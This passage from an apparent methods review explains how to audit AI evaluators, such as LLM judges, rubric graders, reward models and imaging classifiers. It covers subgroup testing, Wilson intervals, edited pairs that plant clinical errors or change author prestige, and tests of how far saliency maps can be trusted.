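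*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors of medical work a list they can use, with 13 error types that clinicians reviewed. It includes dose errors, missed contraindications, fabricated evidence, overgeneralisation and failure to ask for needed information. Most published results by error type concern medicine, so auditors of scientific work will probably have to write their own list and take the first measurements.

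### Which errors graders miss

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six open LLM judges on records of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital system. The judges caught 84% of the faulty records on average and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct ones. The errors were inserted on purpose, as in the next two studies.

| Error | Cases | Detected, average of six judges |
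|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Wrong dose | 18 | 93% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 78% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% |

When the judges failed to flag a misreported value, they had been given the correct one. In nine of a sample of 40 such verdicts, the judge noted the contradiction in its explanation and still called the record safe. Better error detection would not have helped in those nine cases.

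Dose errors look easy to detect in Ghafouri's results, but Farrow and colleagues found them among the errors that rubric scores detected least well. The sound answer got the higher rubric score in most pairs for only three of their 13 error types. Ghafouri's judges were looking for any unsafe action and could see the patient's record. A rubric grader checks only the listed criteria, and the rubric's author can't anticipate every wrong number an answer might contain. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a detection rate for dose errors measured with one evaluator and task will hold for another.

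Missing information is a problem for LLM judges too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one flawed and one sound but otherwise identical. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Doctors may not share this weakness, since physician reviewers in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors. A missed contraindication is often an omission, as when the answer never mentions the pregnancy.

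### Criteria, tasks and difficulty

Agreement also varies by criterion. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open judges with experts on German hospital documents. For summaries of nursing notes, chance-corrected agreement was above 0.9 for every judge on whether the text was organized, comprehensible and succinct, but 0.45 to 0.68 on accuracy. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges came within one point of clinicians on 93% of ratings for conversational quality but 79% for clinical safety. The panel was stricter than the clinicians on safety, so the lower figure doesn't mean it overlooked hazards.

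When an error is rare, a judge can agree closely with experts and still miss most or all cases of it. Suppose 5 of 100 passages are harmful and a judge flags none. It agrees with the experts on 95 passages and has an AC1 of 0.95, although it missed every harmful passage. Pakull and colleagues found a milder version of this in letters to cancer patients. Their judges caught between 13% and 90% of the harmful content, and the one that caught 90% had the lowest AC1, 0.52, against a median of about 0.84. The same caution applies to the GPT-5 grader tested by Zhou and colleagues, which had an AC1 of 0.92 with physicians on criteria that penalise bad content and 0.77 on those that reward good content. If few answers earn a penalty, the 0.92 is weak evidence that the grader finds the ones that do.

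Some studies don't find large differences. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on more than 91% of criteria in every category, task and language. But the human annotations came from eight trained annotators, and all the answers came from one model.

Differences between tasks are easier to interpret when physicians have also graded each other's cases. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial LLM judges with physicians on five tasks.

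| Task | Physicians with each other | Best commercial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning about virtual patients | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The judges fell furthest short of the physicians on treatment decisions, which would look like one of their stronger tasks without the physicians' column. The last column also doesn't show how widely the judges differed. On the landmark cases, Gemini scored 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks.

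There is less evidence on specialties. Zhou and colleagues report results by specialty, but these are scores for the models being graded. Their check of the graders covered 200 cases from a collection spanning 64 departments, or about three per department. In psychiatry, every model they broke down by specialty scored 40% or less, and so did the doctors who had treated the patients. Either psychiatric consultations are unusually hard or the rubrics suit them badly, and only a separate comparison of graders with psychiatrists could show which.

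One person's difficulty ratings are a poor basis for subgroups. The ten physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues agreed only slightly about which questions were hard (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.21). Ratings averaged over several physicians are more useful. The median physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, whereas seven of nine LLM judges declined at most 0.5% overall. An auditor should look closely at how an evaluator scores the answers that physicians declined to judge.

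### How many cases a subgroup needs

Suppose an evaluator is right about 36 of 40 answers containing a dose. That is 90%, but another 40 answers might give a different result. The Wilson interval, which Philipp and colleagues use for the accuracy of their models, estimates the range. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

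margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here the centre is 0.865 and the margin is 0.095, so the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The evaluator could be wrong about anywhere from one dose in twenty-five to nearly one in four. Narrowing the margin to about 5 points takes roughly 140 cases.

Published subgroups are often smaller than 40. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compares LLM judges with clinicians on 30 assessments and reports agreement on 23 for factuality and 26 for omissions. The intervals for these agreement rates are 59% to 88% and 70% to 95%, so the data can't establish which criterion the judges handle better. Ghafouri's table has only 18 dose cases. Nine were tenfold overdoses, and one judge, MedGemma, missed four. Having six judges read the same 18 cases produces 108 verdicts but adds no new kinds of dose error.

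Small subgroups are still enough to reveal a severe failure. If the evaluator had been right about 24 of 40 doses, the interval would run from 45% to 74%, far below the evaluator's 95% accuracy on ordinary answers. But an auditor who tests 20 subgroups should expect about one to look significantly worse by chance. Any weak subgroup found by searching, whether by a person or a program, needs to be confirmed on new cases.

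Rare errors are hard to collect by random sampling. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that physicians considered eight of 120 answers (6.7%) unsafe. The judge flagged all eight, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for its detection rate starts at 68%. The judge also flagged 44% of all answers, so most of its flags were false alarms. If 6.7% of answers are unsafe, physicians would have to read about 600 to find 40 unsafe ones.

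The researchers then built a second kind of test set, with 72 answers chosen to include more unsafe ones. They picked cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. They ignored the judge's scores when choosing, which was essential because a set made up of answers the judge had flagged would leave out the errors it had missed.

### Where to spend the expert hours

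Subgroup testing can be applied to evaluators as easily as balanced testing, but the expert grading takes many hours. At the 15 minutes per case that Hisada and colleagues allowed, two physicians need a combined 20 hours to grade 40 answers and 70 hours to grade 140. Testing four error types with 40 faulty and 40 sound answers each would take 160 hours, and with 140 of each it would take 560. It makes sense to start with 40 of each and grade more only where the result is doubtful and an error could hurt someone.

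Buckley and colleagues improved a smaller judge by training it on as few as two physician-scored cases per task. A handful of labels can therefore be enough to adjust a judge, but measuring how often the adjusted judge is wrong takes as many cases as before.

Reading the errors requires the least work of the three procedures and is probably the best place to start. In the opening example, 1,000 answers would produce 120 disagreements with the experts, 80 involving a dose. Someone reading them would soon notice how many involve a dose, even without subgroup labels. The auditor should first read the answers that the evaluator passed and the experts failed, because those are the ones that would reach a patient or earn a reward in training.

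Automatic subgroup discovery is less certain to transfer to AI evaluators. Clustering an evaluator's internal features requires access to its weights. Without that access, a separate language model can convert the answers into numbers for clustering, an approach similar to that of Halimi and colleagues, but the clusters may reflect only the answers' topics. Two answers that differ only in a decimal point would almost certainly end up in the same cluster.

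## Changing one feature at a time

An edited pair is two versions of the same image or answer that differ in one chosen feature. For example, an auditor can easily write two answers that differ only in a decimal point, so that one gives the correct dose and the other gives ten times as much. An evaluator that checks doses should score them differently. If the scores differ by more than the evaluator's usual noise, the edit must have caused the difference.

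An auditor can change a suspected shortcut, such as the headings in an answer, and check that the score stays the same. The auditor can also plant an error and check that the score falls. An evaluator needs to pass both tests, because one that gives every answer 7 out of 10 would pass the first but fail the second, even if the planted error were a lethal dose.

### Surgical markings on moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affects a network that detects melanoma. The network was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, marked the skin with a surgical pen and photographed them again. They then cropped the marked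 photographs to remove the ink.

| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Specificity (harmless moles cleared) | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, although the moles were the same. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink appeared around melanomas more often than around harmless moles in the training images.

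The AUC fell by only 0.047, because it depends on the order of the scores and the ink tended to raise all of them. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the damage, so a test of an evaluator that uses a pass mark should also compare pass rates.

The cropped photographs are a less clean comparison. The network raised fewer false alarms on them than on the photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have helped by removing distracting skin or making the mole fill more of the picture.

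### Editing scans with generative models

Researchers can add ink to skin with a pen, but they can't remove a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from a patient and leave the chest drain in place. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made this change on X-rays with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. When they erased the pneumothorax and kept the drain, a pneumothorax classifier still gave false positives because it was detecting the drain. A COVID-19 classifier made the same kind of mistake when they erased the signs of disease but kept the markers that differed between hospitals.

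The simplest way to make such an edit is to prompt the generator for the same X-ray without a pneumothorax. But the generator may remove the drain too, because it was trained on collections in which the two usually occur together. If the classifier relies on the drain, its score will then fall, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that it relies on the appearance of the lung. A generator can therefore hide a shortcut if it learned the same confounder as the model under test.

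Pérez-García and colleagues prevent this with two masks. The edit mask marks the area to repaint, and the keep mask covers the drain. After each generation step, the program restores the original content under the keep mask. The rest of the image may change slightly so that no seam shows. The method requires accurate masks and assumes that the disease and the confounder mostly occupy different parts of the image. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) also restricts edits to a region, for the same reason.

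Masks don't help with features that are spread across the whole image, such as signs of the patient's sex. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain how an edit to one feature can spill over into others. A generator may receive a description of the patient that includes sex, race and disease. To make an edit show clearly, the usual technique favours images in proportion to

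p(image) × p(description | image)^w

where w is greater than 1. The exponent applies to the whole description, so an edit meant to add a disease can also exaggerate the patient's sex and race. Xia and colleagues give each group of attributes its own exponent and strengthen only the one they want to change. This reduces the unwanted changes but doesn't rule them out, and it works only for attributes that someone has listed.

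*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) edits the image using evidence from the classifier itself instead of using a generator. With a generator, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the edited image reflects the classifier or the generator's version of a normal X-ray. But an image edited without one may not look like a real X-ray, and a classifier's response to an unrealistic image may reveal little about how it classifies patients' X-rays.

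### Scoring a set of pairs

Suppose an auditor plants one error in each of 100 sound answers, and the evaluator scores all 200 versions separately. The sound version scores higher in 55 pairs, the two tie in 35, and the faulty version scores higher in 10. The paired AUROC (another abbreviation for AUC) counts each tie as half a win:

paired AUROC = (wins + ties/2) / pairs = (55 + 17.5) / 100 = 0.725

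The paired AUC compares each answer only with its own edited copy, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out, unlike in an ordinary AUC. A perfect evaluator scores 1 when the edits plant errors, and should score close to 0.5 when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the author's name.

An evaluator with 45 wins, 55 ties and no losses would also score 0.725. It never prefers the faulty answer but overlooks more errors, so an auditor should report all three counts.

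The losses also give a rough estimate of the noise. A planted error should rarely improve an answer, so most of the 10 losses probably come from inconsistent grading. That inconsistency would produce about as many accidental wins, which leaves about 45 pairs in which the evaluator responded to the error.

Reward models rarely produce ties, so even a tiny difference in scores counts as a win, and it helps to measure how much an edit changes the scores. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, a margin of 0.8. Without its headings, the preferred answer scores 0.9. The margin falls by 1.1 points to −0.3, and the rejected answer now scores higher. Liu and colleagues measure both the shift and the reversal. They average the shifts without their signs, so increases and decreases don't cancel out, but random noise also produces a positive average. An auditor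 should also report the signed average, to show whether the edit tends to raise or lower the score.

### Changing the author of a paper

Prestige is one of the easiest shortcuts to test, because the auditor only has to replace a line at the top of a paper. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Each paper appeared under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The table shows results for five of the models on papers the conference rejected. The paired AUROC is calculated from the published percentages.

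| LLM judge | Higher-ranked university scores higher | Lower-ranked university scores higher | Tie | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% | 0.60 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% | 0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.4% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% | 0.52 |

All nine models favored the higher-ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. The preference matters most for papers near the acceptance threshold. QwQ rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers when they carried the name of a highly ranked university and 7.9% when they carried the name of a lower-ranked one.

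A tie between whole-number ratings can hide a small preference, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also computed a soft rating, the sum of each possible rating multiplied by the probability the model gave it. On this measure, Ministral favored the higher-ranked university in 67.1% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 29.1%. The researchers call this a much stronger hidden bias. But even a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win, so these percentages show that the preference is consistent without showing that it is large. Auditors also need the model's probabilities to calculate soft ratings, and these aren't available for some commercial models.

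The researchers tested other details about the author. For three of the models, listing 100 publications at leading venues instead of none raised the rating in more than 40% of comparisons. Changing the author's gender had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models.

The university comparison can't separate the effect of the university from the effect of the author's apparent nationality, a flaw that is easy to repeat. The researchers matched the authors' names to each university's country, and the lower-ranked group included the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, so changing the university could also change the apparent nationality.

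In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by combining each of 40 names with each of four American universities. They paired Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini then assessed ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, as both an editor and a reviewer.

A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% in the editor role and 0.6% in the reviewer role, which is at most one point on the 100-point scale. The penalty in the editor role appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the reviewer role, the rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a borderline result (p = 0.045).

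These effects are small, perhaps because all ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*. Status could matter more for a borderline paper. The study collected 402,500 responses, but they all concern the same ten papers, so the estimates are more precise for those papers than for papers in general.

Showing any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with a blank author line, more than three times the effect of prestige. Comparing a famous university with a blank line would therefore exaggerate the effect of prestige, so both versions should name an author.

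Before the main test, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers. The published versions were too recent to be in its training data, but earlier versions and press coverage had circulated. A false author line may not affect an evaluator that can identify the real authors. Howell and colleagues therefore changed the titles and abstracts and checked that the model could no longer identify the authors. Anyone using published work in such a test should do the same.

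Both studies tested models from 2024 or early 2025 on research papers, so they don't show how current evaluators treat medical advice. But an auditor can easily copy the design by attributing the same advice to a famous hospital and to an unknown clinic while keeping the doctor's name unchanged.

### Planting errors in medical answers

Farrow and colleagues tested rubric graders in the other direction, by making answers worse. Their 13 error types fall into five groups:

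- Facts: a wrong dose, a wrong threshold (such as a blood pressure target), a wrong treatment or fabricated evidence.
- The patient's situation: a missed contraindication, a wrong diagnosis or an unsupported additional diagnosis.
- Urgency: under-triage, which tells a patient to wait when they need care, or over-triage, which sends them to hospital unnecessarily.
- Omissions: a missing step or warning, or failure to ask for needed information.
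- Confidence: unjustified certainty, or a conclusion stretched to people the evidence doesn't cover.

They planted these errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, LiveMedBench and HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks from clinicians' own work. The procedure for the main results had five steps.

1. OpenAI's o3 model answers the question.
2. Two other models independently decide which error types could apply. An answer that doesn't mention a drug can't contain a dose error, for example. An error type goes forward only if both models agree.
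3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserts one error and lists its changes.
4. A program checks that the listed changes reproduce the edited answer and stay within set limits. A dose error may delete or change up to six tokens (words or parts of words) and add up to six. Fabricated evidence may add up to two sentences.
5. Another model checks that the intended error is present, that it could affect diagnosis or management, and that the answer still reads fluently. If an edit fails either check, the inserting model gets one more attempt.

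Twelve reviewers then examined 117 pairs from HealthBench, with two assigned to each pair. Five were doctors and the others were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One edit replaced acetaminophen or ibuprofen with aspirin for a child with an ear infection. Both reviewers objected, and one named Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction.

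The word "could" sets a low bar for a "yes". The reviewers also saw the changed text highlighted, so the review doesn't show whether they would have noticed the errors themselves. Ratings varied by type of error. Every rating for wrong doses, wrong thresholds and under-triage was "yes". For fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage, the two reviewers agreed on only 36% of pairs, less than the 55% expected by chance. The review therefore supports calling a wrong dose clinically important but doesn't establish whether a fabricated citation is.

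The graders gave most sound and faulty answers the same score.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Sound answer higher | Tie | Faulty answer higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Assuming noise produced as many wins as losses, the HealthBench grader responded to the planted error in only about 20% of pairs. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

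These results held when the researchers changed the model that inserted the errors. Changing the grader raised the AUROC only a little. On a second set of HealthBench pairs, it was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which errors went unseen

The next table shows seven error types on HealthBench. For the last column, three language models checked whether any question-specific criterion concerned the altered content.

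| Error | Pairs | Sound answer higher | Paired AUROC | Questions with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 55 | 73% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 233 | 61% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 44 | 57% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Omission | 226 | 34% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 146 | 20% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 228 | 16% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 436 | 19% | 0.516 | 95% |

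The scores for the last three types, and for overconfidence and additional diagnoses, were not reliably better than guessing. The reviewers had all agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds were important, so the rubrics were missing some of the errors that matter most.

Much of this is because the rubrics didn't cover the error, since a rubric's author can anticipate the need for emergency care more easily than a wrong number. Even a relevant criterion often failed to catch the error. The models counted a criterion as relevant to a dose error if it mentioned the drug, even if it didn't state the correct dose.

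Adding criteria is not enough to solve the problem. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the AUROC was about the same. When the scores differed, the sound answer scored higher 88% of the time on questions with two to six criteria and 68% of the time on those with 16 or more. The additional criteria often broke a tie in favor of the faulty answer.

The graders also caught fewer errors in longer answers. The AUROC was 0.664 for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B (median length 204 tokens) and 0.608 for answers by o3 (median length 492 tokens). Length accounted for roughly 40% of the differences between answering models. A long answer has more chances to earn points from a rubric grader, and the grader may also be more likely to overlook an error in it.

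Other methods can detect some of the missed errors. The researchers took 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores and had a language model check the claims in each answer against web searches. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors as unsupported, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those answers, so some of these flags may be correct.

### Checks on the edits

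An edited pair is useful only if the two versions differ in the intended way and no other. Farrow and colleagues found an unintended difference in MedHallu, a public set of medical questions, each with a correct and a false answer. The correct answers came from research abstracts, and in a subset of 1,000 questions, 510 of them referred to the original study with phrases such as "our findings". More than 85% of the false answers contained no such references. An evaluator could have used the phrasing to tell correct answers from false ones, so the researchers kept only the other 490 pairs.

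| Question to check | Edit to a suspected shortcut | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Did the intended feature change? | The headings are gone | The wrong dose is there |
| Did anything else change? | Facts, numbers and warnings are the same | Length, format and tone are the same |
| Did the quality change? | Experts rate both versions equally | Experts rate the faulty version lower |
| Does the edit leave traces? | The text still reads naturally | The error fits the surrounding text |
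| How much do scores vary anyway? | Score the original twice | Score the original twice |

A program can handle much of the second row. For example, Liu and colleagues reject an edit to a maths or code answer if it changes the numbers. Checking quality takes an expert, who should not know which version is the original. Giving the two versions to different experts is safer, because someone who sees both will notice the edit.

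Editing can leave traces that are easy to overlook. If every edit removes headings, the edited text may be slightly rougher, and the evaluator may be responding to that instead of the missing headings. An auditor can guard against this by adding headings to some plain answers and removing them from some formatted ones. The auditor can also reword a few sentences in another set of answers, without changing their content or format, to measure how much editing alone changes the score.

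Scoring the same text again shows how much of a change in scores is noise. When Farrow and colleagues regraded their 1,921 HealthBench pairs on another day, 13% of the pairs switched among win, tie and loss, but the AUROC moved only from 0.594 to 0.598. The overall result is therefore much more reliable than the result for any single pair, and an auditor should score a pair several times before presenting it as an example.

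An answer should also be sound before an error is planted in it. If it already fails a criterion, a second error of the same kind can't make it fail again, so the two versions will tie and the evaluator will seem to have missed the planted error. Farrow and colleagues didn't verify their original answers, which may explain some of their ties.

### What edited pairs can't find

This method works better on text than on images. A program can list every word that differs between two answers, whereas an edited X-ray may differ in thousands of pixels, and a radiologist can't confirm that each change is harmless. Text edits are also cheap, with model fees of $1,136 for Farrow and colleagues' experiments on the three benchmarks. Like a balanced test, the method works on commercial LLM judges.

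Some features of text are still hard to change alone. Replacing "may help" with "helps" makes an answer sound more confident, but it also changes the claim. Similarly, shortening an answer usually removes some content. Edited pairs give the clearest results for names, headings and single facts. For length, an auditor should also run a balanced test on unedited answers.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. A model that gets a dose wrong on its own may base the rest of its advice on the mistake, whereas an edited answer has one wrong number in otherwise unchanged text. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore only an estimate of how often an evaluator will catch errors in real answers.

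Like balanced tests, edited pairs cover only the features someone has thought of. Reading the evaluator's errors can suggest another feature, such as the mention of a well-known guideline. An edited pair can then show whether the evaluator rewards it.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a judge adds a single point if an answer has headings, bullet points or both, and one answer has both. Removing only the headings doesn't change the score, because the answer still gets the point for its bullet points. Removing only the bullet points doesn't change it either. The auditor would wrongly conclude that neither feature affects the score.

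Howell and colleagues found that the author's gender alone had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's assessments. But the gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

They could detect this because they had tested every name with every university. An auditor can likewise test every combination of a few suspected shortcuts. Four yes-or-no features require 16 versions of each answer, or 800 versions for 50 answers. Scoring them takes little work, but an expert still has to check that all 16 versions of an answer give the same advice.

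## Saliency maps and other explanations

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output, so it might reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. Imaging researchers have used such maps for years, and several groups have tested how far an auditor can rely on them.

### How a gradient map works

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. The network computes a score S for one diagnosis from the image x. A program then works backwards through the layers, as it does in training, and finds how quickly S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

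map = ∂S/∂x

The program usually ignores the signs and displays large values as bright spots. The calculation is quick, but it requires the network's weights.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers: d, for how visible a chest drain is, and c, for how collapsed the lung looks. The score is 3d + c, capped at 1. In an image with d = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the score is 0.5. The gradient is 3 for the drain and 1 for the lung, so the map correctly shows that the network is more sensitive to the drain. In an image with d = 1 and c = 0.5, the score is at its maximum. A small change in either number has no effect, so the gradient is zero for both and the map is blank, even though erasing the drain would halve the score.

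A popular alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one, then multiplies each pixel's average by its value. In the second image, this assigns 0.86 to the drain and 0.14 to the collapsed lung, which add up to the score of 1. Yet erasing the collapse would leave the score at 1, because the drain alone is enough to reach the maximum. A feature's attribution, the credit a method assigns to it, can therefore differ from the effect of removing it.

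Three other methods are common. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarse heatmap.

Saliency maps have exposed real shortcuts. In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks, the maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is left or right. A letter at the edge of an X-ray can't be a sign of disease, so anyone who saw the map would suspect a shortcut.

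### Tests of the maps themselves

A map can also look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made new maps at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

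Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backprop and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM gave almost the same picture however many layers the researchers randomised. Those pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible, so a viewer could easily have missed the change.

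Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the network, but not that it points to the right place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared maps from eight methods with outlines of pneumothorax on X-rays. Its measure, the AUPRC, is roughly the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, averaged over different cutoffs for "highlighted". The best method scored 0.224 and the worst 0.024. The study also averaged the outlines from its training and validation images into a single picture and used that as the map for every patient. This picture scored 0.142, significantly better than four of the methods and not significantly different from three.

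Radiologists locate findings on chest radiographs much more accurately than saliency maps do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested Grad-CAM maps on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for another. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

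A map can match the outlines poorly and still be accurate. If a network detects pneumothorax by the drain, an accurate map would highlight the drain and miss the collapsed lung. A low score may reflect a bad map, a network that uses a shortcut, or both.

Chapagai and colleagues therefore also asked whether a map can warn that a particular prediction is wrong. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their networks reported were false, depending on the network and hospital. For each finding, the researchers divided the share of the map's highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the networks rely more on the chest when they are right, this ratio should be higher for correct findings than for false ones.

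| Hospital | AUC of the map ratio | AUC of the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi (two hospitals) | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The table shows how well each measure separated correct findings from false ones for the first network. Although the maps had passed the randomisation check, the map ratio was useless at two of the three sites and worse than plain confidence at all of them. Adding it to the confidence score never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi it lowered the AUC, because maps centred more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

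The ratio is a crude measure, since a chest drain is also in the chest. Chapagai and colleagues point out a more basic problem with any network that uses global average pooling, a common type of final layer. Its heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the numbers that add up to its score, so the heatmap isn't independent evidence about whether the score is right.

### A planted tag, stripe and blur

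Auditors most need help finding shortcuts that nobody has identified yet. Earlier studies conflicted on whether explanations provide that help. In one well-known case, an explanation method showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but in several user studies people struggled to find faults using explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to resolve this conflict in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the shortcuts themselves.

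They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the planted class, added the signal, and counted how many switched:

spurious score = images that switch to the planted class / images tested

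If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older children changed the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score would be 0.9. The researchers classified a network as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

They then compared saliency maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything above 0.75 a strong one. They used it in three ways:

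- **Known signal:** how closely the defective network's map of a tagged image resembles a map that highlights only the tag. High is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely the two networks' maps resemble each other on untagged images. If they look alike, an auditor who has only untagged images has no reason to suspect the defective network.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' maps resemble each other on tagged images. If they look alike, a map may suggest that a normal network uses the tag.

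| Images | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Knees | Known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Knees | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
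| Dogs | Known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Guided Backprop was the best at showing a known tag, although it had failed the randomisation check. It also had the highest false alarm figures. It may highlight a tag's sharp edges whether or not the network uses them. The other methods also gave false alarms, producing maps that moderately resembled a map of the tag alone even when a normal network ignored the tag.

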